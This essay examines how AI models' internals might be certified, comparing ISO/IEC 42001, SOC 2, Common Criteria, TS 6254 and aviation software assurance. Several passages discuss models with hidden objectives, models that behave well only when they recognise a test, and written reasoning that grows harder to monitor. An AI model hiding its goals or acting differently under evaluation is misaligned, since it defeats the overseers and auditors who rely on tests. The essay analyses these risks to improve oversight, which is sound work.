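# Interpretability certification for AI models, and what it could take from ISO, SOC 2 and aviation certification

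## What certifying a model's internals would mean

Interpretability certification is a proposal for an independent body to examine how an AI model computes its answers and issue a certificate if the model meets a written set of requirements. For example, a developer about to release a model might tell a regulator that the model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that steers its behaviour without showing in its ordinary answers. The regulator could ask the model thousands of test questions, but a model with a hidden objective could answer all of them well. The regulator would therefore want an outside expert to check the claim by studying the numbers inside the model, and to sign a conclusion. A government or a large customer could then refuse any model that came without one.

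Developers already make claims like this on their own authority. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model's aims conflict with what its developers intended. Anthropic supports the claim with four others, about its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the particular training these models had, and the results of its own alignment assessment. None of the four alone goes further than "unlikely", so the stronger wording presumably comes from combining them. On 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic candidly raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because disclosures about how models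 had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### From a standard to a certificate

Certification has an established vocabulary, which people writing about AI often use loosely. A standard is a document that sets out agreed practices or requirements. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law can make one mandatory, according to *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) by the Certification Working Group, a group of academics, auditors and company staff that the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute helped set up. Conformity assessment is any procedure for checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. An audit is one such procedure, though it may produce only a private list of faults. The auditor collects records, interviews staff, perhaps repeats some tests, and compares the findings with the requirements.

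ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017), the International Accreditation Forum, then an international body for the organisations that approve certifiers, complained of companies that "certify" themselves against a management standard. A company's own statement is called a supplier's declaration of conformity, and the developer in the example above has made something close to one. Specific requirements are as essential as independence, because a certifier without a written list of them has nothing to compare the model with.

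Attestation is the most confusing of these terms because it has two meanings. NIST, the US standards agency, uses it in Special Publication 2000-01 as a heading that covers suppliers' declarations, certification and accreditation. Accountants use it more narrowly, for an auditor's opinion on a statement that the audited organisation has made. A SOC 2 report, which software companies show to customers as evidence about their security controls, is an attestation in the accountants' sense and not a certificate. If the question were whether a model had a hidden objective, an auditor giving an attestation would start from the developer's own statement about the model and say whether it was fair, while a certifier would start from requirements that somebody else had written.

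Who checks the certifier? That is the job of accreditation, which StandardsPortal's *Glossary* defines as third-party attestation that an assessor is competent to carry out specific tasks. The word "specific" is important here, because a body with long experience of certifying factories' quality management may have nobody on its staff who can study a neural network. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada do most of this work. ISO does none of it. As ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification* points out, the organisation develops standards but neither certifies anyone nor accredits certifiers. Accreditation is not always compulsory either: ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves it to each certifier to decide whether to seek it, at least for management system standards. IAF took a stricter line, and counted a quality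 management system as certified only if the certificate came from an accredited body. (IAF itself closed on 1 January 2026 and now refers visitors to a body called Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.)

Certification becomes licensing when the law forbids releasing a model without a certificate. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration treats mandatory certification this way in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024). The agency thought it impractical to require certificates for all AI systems, but reported that some commenters strongly supported licensing high-risk foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products.

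Certification starts with demand from a government or a market for some assurance. A standards body writes the requirements, an accreditation body vouches for the certifier, the certifier examines the product, and a regulator or buyer acts on the certificate. The Certification Working Group was most concerned about the first step. Its members held that governments have to decide what certification is for, because standards committees are the wrong place to set social objectives and assessors cannot check for something nobody has specified. The group also found no agreement on which company in a long AI supply chain is responsible for which claim.

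### Behaviour that nobody wrote

With ordinary software, an examiner can at least read the program. If a video game character speaks a line, a programmer put it there. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is instead a very long series of simple arithmetic operations, and what it does depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

An algorithm, not a person, sets a model's weights. Engineers start with random values, run text through the network and have it predict the next word. The algorithm measures the error in the prediction and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After a huge number of repetitions, the network predicts text well. Engineers then run further rounds of training, in which the algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. They choose the data and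 the scoring, but they never write a rule such as "be honest". Training keeps weights that score well, whatever the internal reason, and a model that aims to help people can score the same as one that aims to please the grader. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei borrowed his Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". He compared the process to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the conditions but not the exact shape.

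When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed, and they are the same for every user. At every step, the network combines them with the input to produce further numbers, called activations, which differ with each input. Anyone who has the model on their own computers can see both the weights and the activations, but they are hard to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the activations hold a great deal of information about what a model is computing, yet a person who looks at them sees only long lists of numbers.

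Interpretability is the study of what a model computes internally and why it produces the outputs it does. Amodei gave the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model reached the answer through intermediate steps, rather than simply recalling a memorised answer. An internal pattern for "Dallas" triggered one for "Texas", which together with "capital" triggered "Austin". Other researchers can test this finding by changing the model's internal values and seeing how the answer changes.

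Explainability, by contrast, aims to give a person a usable account of an output. A bank that turns down a mortgage may have to give reasons, and a list of the factors that counted against the applicant can be enough, whether or not it describes what happened inside the model. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) cites work on SHAP, a popular method that gives each input factor a share of the credit for an output. A developer can rig a model so that SHAP credits harmless factors while the decision depends on a sensitive one, such as race. A certificate based only on explanations of that sort could go to a model that discriminates. Interpretability can have the same problem, and Sengupta and colleagues warn of "explanation theater", persuasive stories about a model's insides that fail under scrutiny.

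How much of this an assessor can study depends on their access to the model. Black-box access lets an assessor send inputs to a model and read its outputs, including any reasoning it writes out before its answer. White-box access lets an assessor examine and run tests on the weights and activations. Black-box methods may be losing some of their value. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of a model's reasoning is visible in its text, assessors have more reason to examine its activations.

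### Four things a certificate could cover

Calling a model "certified" doesn't specify what the certifier examined. The easiest thing to certify is the developer's process: who approves a release, whether the company runs interpretability tests, and what it does when a test finds a problem. Management standards already work this way. The Certification Working Group said that early AI standards of this type focused on how organisations make and carry out decisions, and that some deliberately left the meaning of "responsible" open. A company could follow its process, hold a valid certificate and still release a model with a hidden objective.

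A certifier could instead examine a testing method, much as a laboratory checks a breathalyser before the police may rely on it. The certificate would state, for instance, how often a tool finds a problem that researchers have planted in a model. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check the tool's results. But a tool that finds planted problems in current models may miss problems that arise naturally in later ones.

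The regulator in the example asked for a certificate about a property of the model itself, that this set of weights has no hidden objective. This would be the most useful kind of certificate and by far the hardest to support, because the certifier has to vouch that something is absent. It would also depend on a method that someone had already shown to work.

A certifier could also grade a model's readability, meaning how well an outsider can understand it, without ruling on whether its objectives are good. A readable model could still have a bad objective, but an auditor would have a better chance of finding it. Sengupta and colleagues propose that developers design for readability from the start, with separable parts that an auditor can inspect one at a time and "audit hooks" that keep unalterable records of internal states. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating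 AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that US federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. That would require ranking systems by interpretability, and the memo concedes that such a ranking is hard to define at present and that standard metrics may be premature.

Public debate often confuses these four senses, and developers have an interest in letting people mistake a process certificate for a statement about the model. As of December 2026, no scheme appears to use interpretability evidence to certify a general-purpose model in any of the four senses.

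### Where the idea came from

Proposals to certify AI systems predate the hope of doing so by examining their internals. The Certification Working Group began its research in 2021. Amodei's essay gave the idea of examining internals its best-known form. He wanted a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again, much as doctors use MRI before and after treatment. He expected performing and formalising such tests to be a key part of Anthropic's decisions about deploying its most capable models.

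In a footnote he described something close to an auditor's idea of independence. Training can make a model look well-behaved when it isn't, and a scan is informative only if it has played no part in the training. Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a model directly on the scan's results, and should not consult the scan too often while adjusting the training, since each use lets the results influence the training a little. A scheme that let developers retrain and resubmit until they passed would have this problem.

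Amodei preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability before release. He did not ask for compulsory scans because he thought the practice so undeveloped that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and he bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Later in 2025, Sengupta and colleagues at the company Lexsi Labs explicitly linked interpretability to certification. They argued that evidence about a model's internal causes could support certifiers, insurers and buyers, but admitted that the tools, training and institutions for this did not exist at scale.

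The hope of routine scans has since partly come true. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described a tool that turns activations into sentences. Anthropic had used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model's internal state suggested a belief that it was being tested, though its output did not mention this. By October, Anthropic had reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it included interpretability evidence in all its recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

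Anthropic's *Previous goals* records a goal from February 2026 that included using interpretability to add "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had only moderate confidence in that part of the goal, though it had high confidence in the rest. It warned that applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than the time before release, which would be a problem for a certificate that has to be ready on launch day. Anthropic retired the goal in its current form on 19 October, saying that it wanted to think about which alignment goals were most effective.

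Researchers have also adopted less ambitious, or at least different, goals. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could work on directly. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Both teams still study models' internals, and Lindsey cites a growing need to do so as one reason for the change. But neither team now puts its main effort into the complete account of a model that would make a finding that nothing is wrong easy to believe.

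Amodei (2026) returns to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists how well developers can look inside a model among the things that decide whether people lose control of it, and sets out principles for legislation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. For the regulator in the example, this is better than relying on the developer's word, but a published risk assessment does not certify that a model meets a written standard.

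## How ISO and SOC 2 audits work and what they show about a model

Auditors already certify companies that build AI models against a written standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI work. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold certificates, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, which calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". If the regulator worried about a hidden objective asked a developer for its credentials today, the developer would probably send its ISO certificate and a SOC 2 report.

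### Certifying a management system

A developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first chooses and writes down the scope, meaning the offices, teams and AI products that its management system covers. If it includes the service it sells to customers but leaves out its research models, the certificate applies only to the service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have certificates for parts of their AI operations. The developer also gives a reason for adopting or omitting each of the 38 controls in an annex to the standard.

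The certifier follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rulebook for bodies that certify management systems, which splits the first audit into two stages. Stage 1 is mostly a test of whether the developer is ready for stage 2. The auditor reads the developer's documents, checks that the scope makes sense, and finds out whether the developer has audited itself and whether senior managers have reviewed the results. In stage 2 the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether people do what the documents describe. For example, the auditor might pick a few past model releases and ask for the risk assessment, test plan and approval for each.

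If the developer has failed to meet a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity. A missing signature on one risk assessment out of twenty would probably be minor, and the certifier only has to accept the developer's plan for fixing it. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the whole management system can do its job, for example if the developer never carried out the impact assessments that the standard requires. The certifier can't issue a certificate until it has verified the fix, and if that takes more than six months, it must repeat stage 2. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

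The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns about once a year for a surveillance audit, which samples part of the management system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. None of these visits has to coincide with the release of a new model. The developer must report significant changes to its management system, but a new model built under the same procedures may not count as a significant change.

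ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers in fields from food safety to quality management, so in 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, with further requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. In January 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service made BSI, the British Standards Institution, the first certifier accredited under the British scheme for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI also advertises accreditation from the American body ANAB and the Dutch body RvA. In July, CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported that Aprio, an accounting and advisory firm, had gained accreditation. These accreditations cover audits of AI management systems and do not extend to studying a model's activations.

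A certificate would show the regulator that the developer assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them, documents its decisions, monitors performance and responds to problems. As CEPA points out, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. A developer could include interpretability tests in its procedures, because ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on defining how to verify and validate AI systems and by what criteria. The auditor would check that the developer had run the tests. But the developer would choose the tests and the criteria, and a criterion as weak as "the interpretability team has looked at the model" might be enough to pass.

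*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells the auditor to determine whether technical audits such as "model explainability tests" are "formalized and documented". For evidence of independent assessment, it refers the auditor to the provider's SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 reports, so one audit may rest largely on others. Some steps are more demanding. For example, the auditor takes a sample of models and confirms that each went through adversarial testing and a bias assessment before release, but the auditor is still checking that somebody else ran those tests.

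### SOC 2 and the auditor's opinion

SOC 2 comes from accounting. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, owns the scheme, and only a licensed accounting firm can sign a report. The company's managers first describe their system and make an assertion, a formal statement that the description is fair and that their controls meet the criteria. Assertions use fairly standard wording. In Fino Partners' *SOC 1 Report for Fino Partner Inc* (2026), an example of the related report on controls over financial reporting, management asserts that the description "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's system. The accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion.

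The requirements come from the AICPA's trust services criteria, which cover five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add other categories. Under each criterion, the AICPA lists optional "points of focus" that a good control might address. If a criterion calls for the company to restrict access to its data, for example, the company decides how to do this, and the accountant judges whether its method is good enough.

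In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date. A Type II report covers a period, often three months to a year, and includes a further opinion on whether the controls worked throughout it. To test one control, the accountant might take 25 employees who left during the year and check that the company closed each person's account on time. The Type II report lists the tests and their results, so a customer can see any failures.

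A company can still get an unqualified opinion if a few controls fail, because other controls may cover the gap. If the company missed a criterion in a way that matters, the accountant gives a qualified opinion, saying that the controls were effective except in that respect. If the failures affect the whole system, the accountant gives an adverse opinion. An accountant who can't get enough evidence may qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

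Interpretability certification would need the range of opinions that SOC 2 allows. If an auditor found no hidden objective but could make no sense of a large share of the model's activations, the auditor couldn't express that through an ISO certificate, which a company either has or doesn't have. An accountant doing a SOC 2 audit would treat the unexplained activations as missing evidence and would have to reflect that in the opinion.

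The AICPA is updating the SOC 2 criteria to address AI. In October, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data and automated decisions. None of these concerns what a model computes internally. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. A separate proposal would change the rules on how companies describe their systems (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

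### Evaluating a product under Common Criteria

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit and a SOC 2 examination both look at an organisation's controls. Common Criteria, which ISO and the IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408, is a scheme for evaluating products. North American and European governments developed it in the 1990s for the security of things like smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. (Confusingly, accountants also use "common criteria" as a name for the security part of SOC 2. The two are unrelated.)

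An evaluation can start from a protection profile, which lists the threats a type of product faces and the security functions it needs. Government agencies and groups of buyers often write these profiles. A profile for smart cards might include a thief who measures a chip's power consumption to work out its secret key. The vendor then writes a security target, which identifies the exact version of the product and states the vendor's claims about it. The vendor can claim conformity with a protection profile or write its own list of threats and functions. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against the security target, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

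The depth of the examination depends on the evaluation assurance level, or EAL.

| Level | Official name | What the level adds, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests against a description of what the product does |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | A basic design description and the vendor's own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | More thorough testing, and checks on how the vendor protects its development work |
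| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A detailed design, and access to the source code |
| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in structured notation, and tests that imitate a more capable attacker |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A complete mapping between design and code, and tests that imitate a highly capable attacker |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A mathematical specification, with proofs that the design matches it |

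A higher level means the laboratory examined the claims more closely, not that the claims were more ambitious. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002, but the protection profile behind the certificate assumed friendly users and only casual or accidental attempts to break in, conditions that few computers on the internet met. The US programme has since moved away from levels and now requires products to conform exactly to an approved protection profile. These profiles specify the tests for each requirement, so different laboratories do much the same work.

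Of the three schemes, Common Criteria is the closest to what an interpretability certificate would need. Its certificate covers one fixed version of a product, much as a certificate for a model would cover one set of weights. The vendor has to make claims about the product itself, and from EAL4 upwards the evaluators see the code as well as the paperwork. Someone other than the vendor can also write the requirements. Our regulator could commission a protection profile for general-purpose models that listed a hidden objective among the threats, and every developer would then have to address that threat.

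The comparison does not hold at the higher levels, where evaluators check that each part of the code does what the engineers' written design states. A neural network's weights have no such design, so a researcher has to infer one from the finished model and test it without an original for comparison.

The vulnerability analysis transfers better. At every level, the evaluators look for flaws that an attacker with a certain amount of skill, time and equipment could exploit. If they find none, they can report that a search of that intensity found nothing. A similar claim about hidden objectives would be weaker than saying that a model has none, but much easier to defend.

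### Why nobody can certify against TS 6254

A protection profile needs requirements, and hardly any exist for interpretability. The closest thing to a written standard is TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability and interpretability that ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It sets out what users, developers, auditors and regulators might want from an explanation, and what to consider at each stage of a system's life, from inception to retirement. More than half of the document describes and classifies methods, including ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes), techniques for explaining a single decision or a whole model after training, and models simple enough for a person to read. An annex covers concerns and limitations.

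TS 6254 deliberately makes no distinction between explainability and interpretability, and uses "explainability" for both. That is reasonable in a survey of methods, but its definitions would cause problems in a certificate. An explanation can express either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which only has to be sufficient for reaching the same decision. Suppose a bank's model turned down a mortgage because of the applicant's race, and the applicant's income was also low enough to justify refusal. "Your income is too low" would count as an explanation under this definition. TS 6254 also allows an explanation for an end user to put comprehension ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That makes sense for a mortgage applicant, who needs an explanation they can act on, but not for a regulator, who needs to know how the model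 reached its decision.

Better definitions wouldn't make TS 6254 certifiable, because its stated scope is to describe methods and give guidance on where they apply. In ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and a certifier needs requirements. Two developers could both follow the guidance, choose different methods, and get opposite answers about the same model. An assessor couldn't fail either of them without knowing which method to use for which property, how accurate it has to be, and what result counts as a failure. One online shop nonetheless displays a "Get Certified" box, with links to certification bodies, on the page where it sells the specification. BSI's *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025) instead presents TS 6254 as more detailed guidance to go with ISO/IEC 42001.

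Other standards have the same problem as TS 6254. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues built with the Swiss certifier CertX. They analysed 38 documents, including standards, guidelines and EU legislation, and found that regulations and standards give no clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use. So they selected 95 technical methods themselves and broke each objective into "means of compliance" that a certifier could check.

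The requirements of their explainability objective depend on the type of model. For a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results, the applicant must specify the attributes that mattered most, and anyone can confirm these with simple arithmetic. For a decision tree, the applicant lists the branches that the model followed. For more complex models, the applicant documents its explanation methods and chooses a type and scope of explanation proportionate to the needs of the people concerned. A certifier can check that this document exists, but would struggle to fail a large language model on that basis.

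### Adding technical tests to SOC 2

The accountants have begun to add tests of the product. On 19 October 2026 the AICPA announced a joint certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that writes standards for AI agents and arranges insurance for them. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing refunds, rather than just answering questions. According to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, the partners call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, it also includes technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter. The scheme is still in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early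 2027.

BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the AIUC-1 process as adversarial testing combined with a structured audit. BSI itself does the audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and operational controls. A company that already has AI governance may get certified in 5 to 10 weeks, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Sensiba, a firm provisionally accredited as an AIUC-1 auditor, says that companies certified to ISO 42001 have a head start because many of the controls overlap.

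This is closer to product evaluation than SOC 2 alone, because testers attack the agent and see what it does. But they test behaviour, so a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could pass every quarter. CompliancePoint's list of controls mentions internals only once, in a requirement to keep a repository of model cards, datasheets and "interpretability reports" for major systems. Under that wording, the reports do not have to reach any particular conclusion. Many companies that sell agents build them on another developer's model, so they could file only what that developer chose to share.

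### How these audits fail, and what their defenders reply

A narrow scope can make an audit misleading even when no one breaks a rule. Desai runs Schellman, which sells these assessments and so has an interest in stricter rules for its competitors. She describes a developer that hires an evaluator for a narrow job and gets a favourable report. If the main risks lie outside the scope, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. SOC 2 rules also let a company "carve out" its suppliers, so the report on a chatbot company may leave out the controls of the developer that supplies its model.

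Other failures come from speed. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, experienced SOC auditors complain about software vendors that promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours. SOC 2 examinations never use that term. Most of these vendors aren't accounting firms and can't sign reports, so some have built networks of often small firms that can. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said of one kind of product that you could compare any five reports and "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". A rushed examiner may also rely too heavily on asking the client whether a control works.

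The most serious allegations concern Delve, a start-up that automated compliance work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused the company in *Delve* of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that then rubber-stamped them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog and a weak source, describes an analysis of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports that found conclusions written in advance. Delve disputes the claims. According to Inc., it attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates, though several clients have announced they are moving to rivals.

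Similar wording proves little by itself, because honest reports on similar companies also share templates. Writing conclusions before seeing the evidence would be much harder to excuse, and a customer with only the finished report could not have detected it. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) argues that the allegations reveal a gap between what a report says and what happens inside the vendor. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face liability.

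The software vendors defend these audits by arguing that their tools make SOC 2 cheaper and open to more companies. Even their critics agree that pulling evidence directly from a client's systems is better than collecting dozens of screenshots. Senior auditors say that a rubber-stamped report breaks the existing standards, and that the remedy is to enforce those standards, if necessary by reporting the firm to its state board. The AICPA has given guidance on SOC 2 risks to its peer reviewers, who check other firms' work, and is considering a quality badge for firms. It has also drafted stronger rules on evidence, although Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) found no final version as of August.

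These measures could reduce fraud and carelessness, but they wouldn't help detect the hidden objective, because even an honest and thorough SOC 2 examination doesn't test for one.

Some defenders argue that the fault lies with readers who expect too much of the audits. The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to people who know enough about the system to understand them, and ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee that a model is safe. CEPA, a think tank, still considers the ISO certificate valuable to nervous customers while governments struggle to come up with alternatives. An executive at Synthesia, a London AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given it structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy. This is a fair defence of the audits as evidence about companies, and a regulator could sensibly ask for them for that purpose if it also asked for separate evidence about the model.

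## How aviation certifies software and machine learning

Aviation regulators examine the product as well as the company that makes it. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until a government agency has approved its design, including the software. That agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Politicians who call for an "FAA for AI" often mean an agency that can refuse approval. A regulator worried about a hidden objective in an AI model could learn at least as much from how these agencies treat software, because they require someone to look inside the program when it performs functions whose failure would be dangerous.

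### From a hazard to a failure rate

Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, and the crash killed all 223 people on board. Suppose a manufacturer is writing software that unlocks the reversers on a new aircraft.

Its engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function could go wrong and what would follow. The aircraft would need more runway if the reversers failed to deploy on landing, and it could crash if they deployed in flight. The engineers put each failure into one of five severity classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". Deployment in flight is classed as catastrophic, which means many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

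The severity class determines how unlikely a failure must be. A catastrophic failure must have an expected rate of less than one per billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Regulators derived that number from accident records. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. To do no worse, a new design could have at most one such accident per ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and divided that rate equally among them.

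Designers reach such low failure rates for mechanical parts through redundancy. If two independent locks each fail about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Duplicating software helps much less, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes.

### Why testing is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer relies on testing alone to show that the software is reliable, and the software fails at an unknown but constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If testers see no failures in n hours, the 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05)/n, which is about 3/n.

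After 3,000 hours without a failure, the testers could therefore say with 95% confidence that the software fails less than once in a thousand hours. To show less than one failure in a billion hours, they would need about three billion hours of testing, which would take one computer about 340,000 years and a thousand computers 340 years. A single failure in n hours of testing would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, and fixing the fault would produce a new program with no test record.

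The same formula applies to an AI model. If testers drew a million prompts at random from real use and found no harmful answer, the bound would be three harmful answers per million. A model that handled a billion prompts a day could still produce 3,000 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the software behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognised tests and behaved well only in them would violate that assumption, and adding more prompts would not fix this.

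### Design assurance levels and traceability

Nobody can measure such a low failure rate, so instead of requiring one for software, regulators ask the manufacturer to develop and check the software with a degree of rigour that matches how severe a failure would be. This degree of rigour is called the design assurance level (DAL). The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It contains 71 objectives, covering plans, requirements, design, code, tests, version control and quality assurance. For some objectives, the person who checks the work must not be the person who did it.

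| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives (with independent checks) | Parts of the code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Below 1 in a billion | 71 (30) | Statements, decisions, and each condition's effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | Below 1 in 10 million | 69 (18) | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | Below 1 in 100,000 | 62 (5) | Statements |
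| D | Minor | Below 1 in 1,000, for reference only | 26 (2) | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | None | 0 | No requirement |

At level D, where a failure would have minor effects, testers check the program against its high-level requirements and can treat the code largely as a black box. From level C upwards, where a failure would have more serious effects, the objectives also cover the detailed design and the source code.

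The reverser software is level A, so its engineers must link every requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it. For example, the requirement "The reversers shall not deploy in flight" leads to a software requirement to unlock them only on the ground, then to detailed requirements about reading the wheel sensors, and then to particular lines of code. The code must also link back to the requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that reviewers report any code that no requirement calls for, even if it works correctly. The equivalent in an AI model would be a hidden objective, since nobody asked for that either.

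Structural coverage checks whether the tests have exercised the code. In a simplified version, the program unlocks the reversers if the pilot has pulled the lever and either the left or right wheels carry weight. One test in which they unlock would execute every statement, and adding a test in which they stay locked would cover both outcomes of the decision. Level A also requires evidence that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage. Four tests would be enough here. Three have the lever pulled, with weight on the left wheels only, on the right wheels only and on neither. The fourth has the lever released and weight on the left wheels only. If some code remains unexercised, the engineers have either missed a test or found code that no requirement explains.

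Reviewers for the regulator examine the manufacturer's plans, sample its records at several stages, and read a final summary that lists any open problems. The regulator approves the software as part of the aircraft's design, for which it issues a type certificate. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) states that in the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation rules governs this process, and large passenger aircraft must meet the airworthiness standards in Part 25. After certification, separate rules on continuing airworthiness apply to faults and changes.

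### What the 737 MAX review missed

Boeing's 737 MAX received its certificate under this system in 2017. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died.

MCAS met its requirements, but Boeing had made mistakes earlier, in the hazard assessment. It classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The rule against single faults applies to catastrophic failures, so this classification let Boeing rely on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees,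 and its assessment did not properly consider repeated activations. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' employees, who act for the agency but are still paid by the manufacturers. The FAA played only a limited part in reviewing MCAS, and an international panel of regulators concluded that the agency knew too little about the system to assess it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS.

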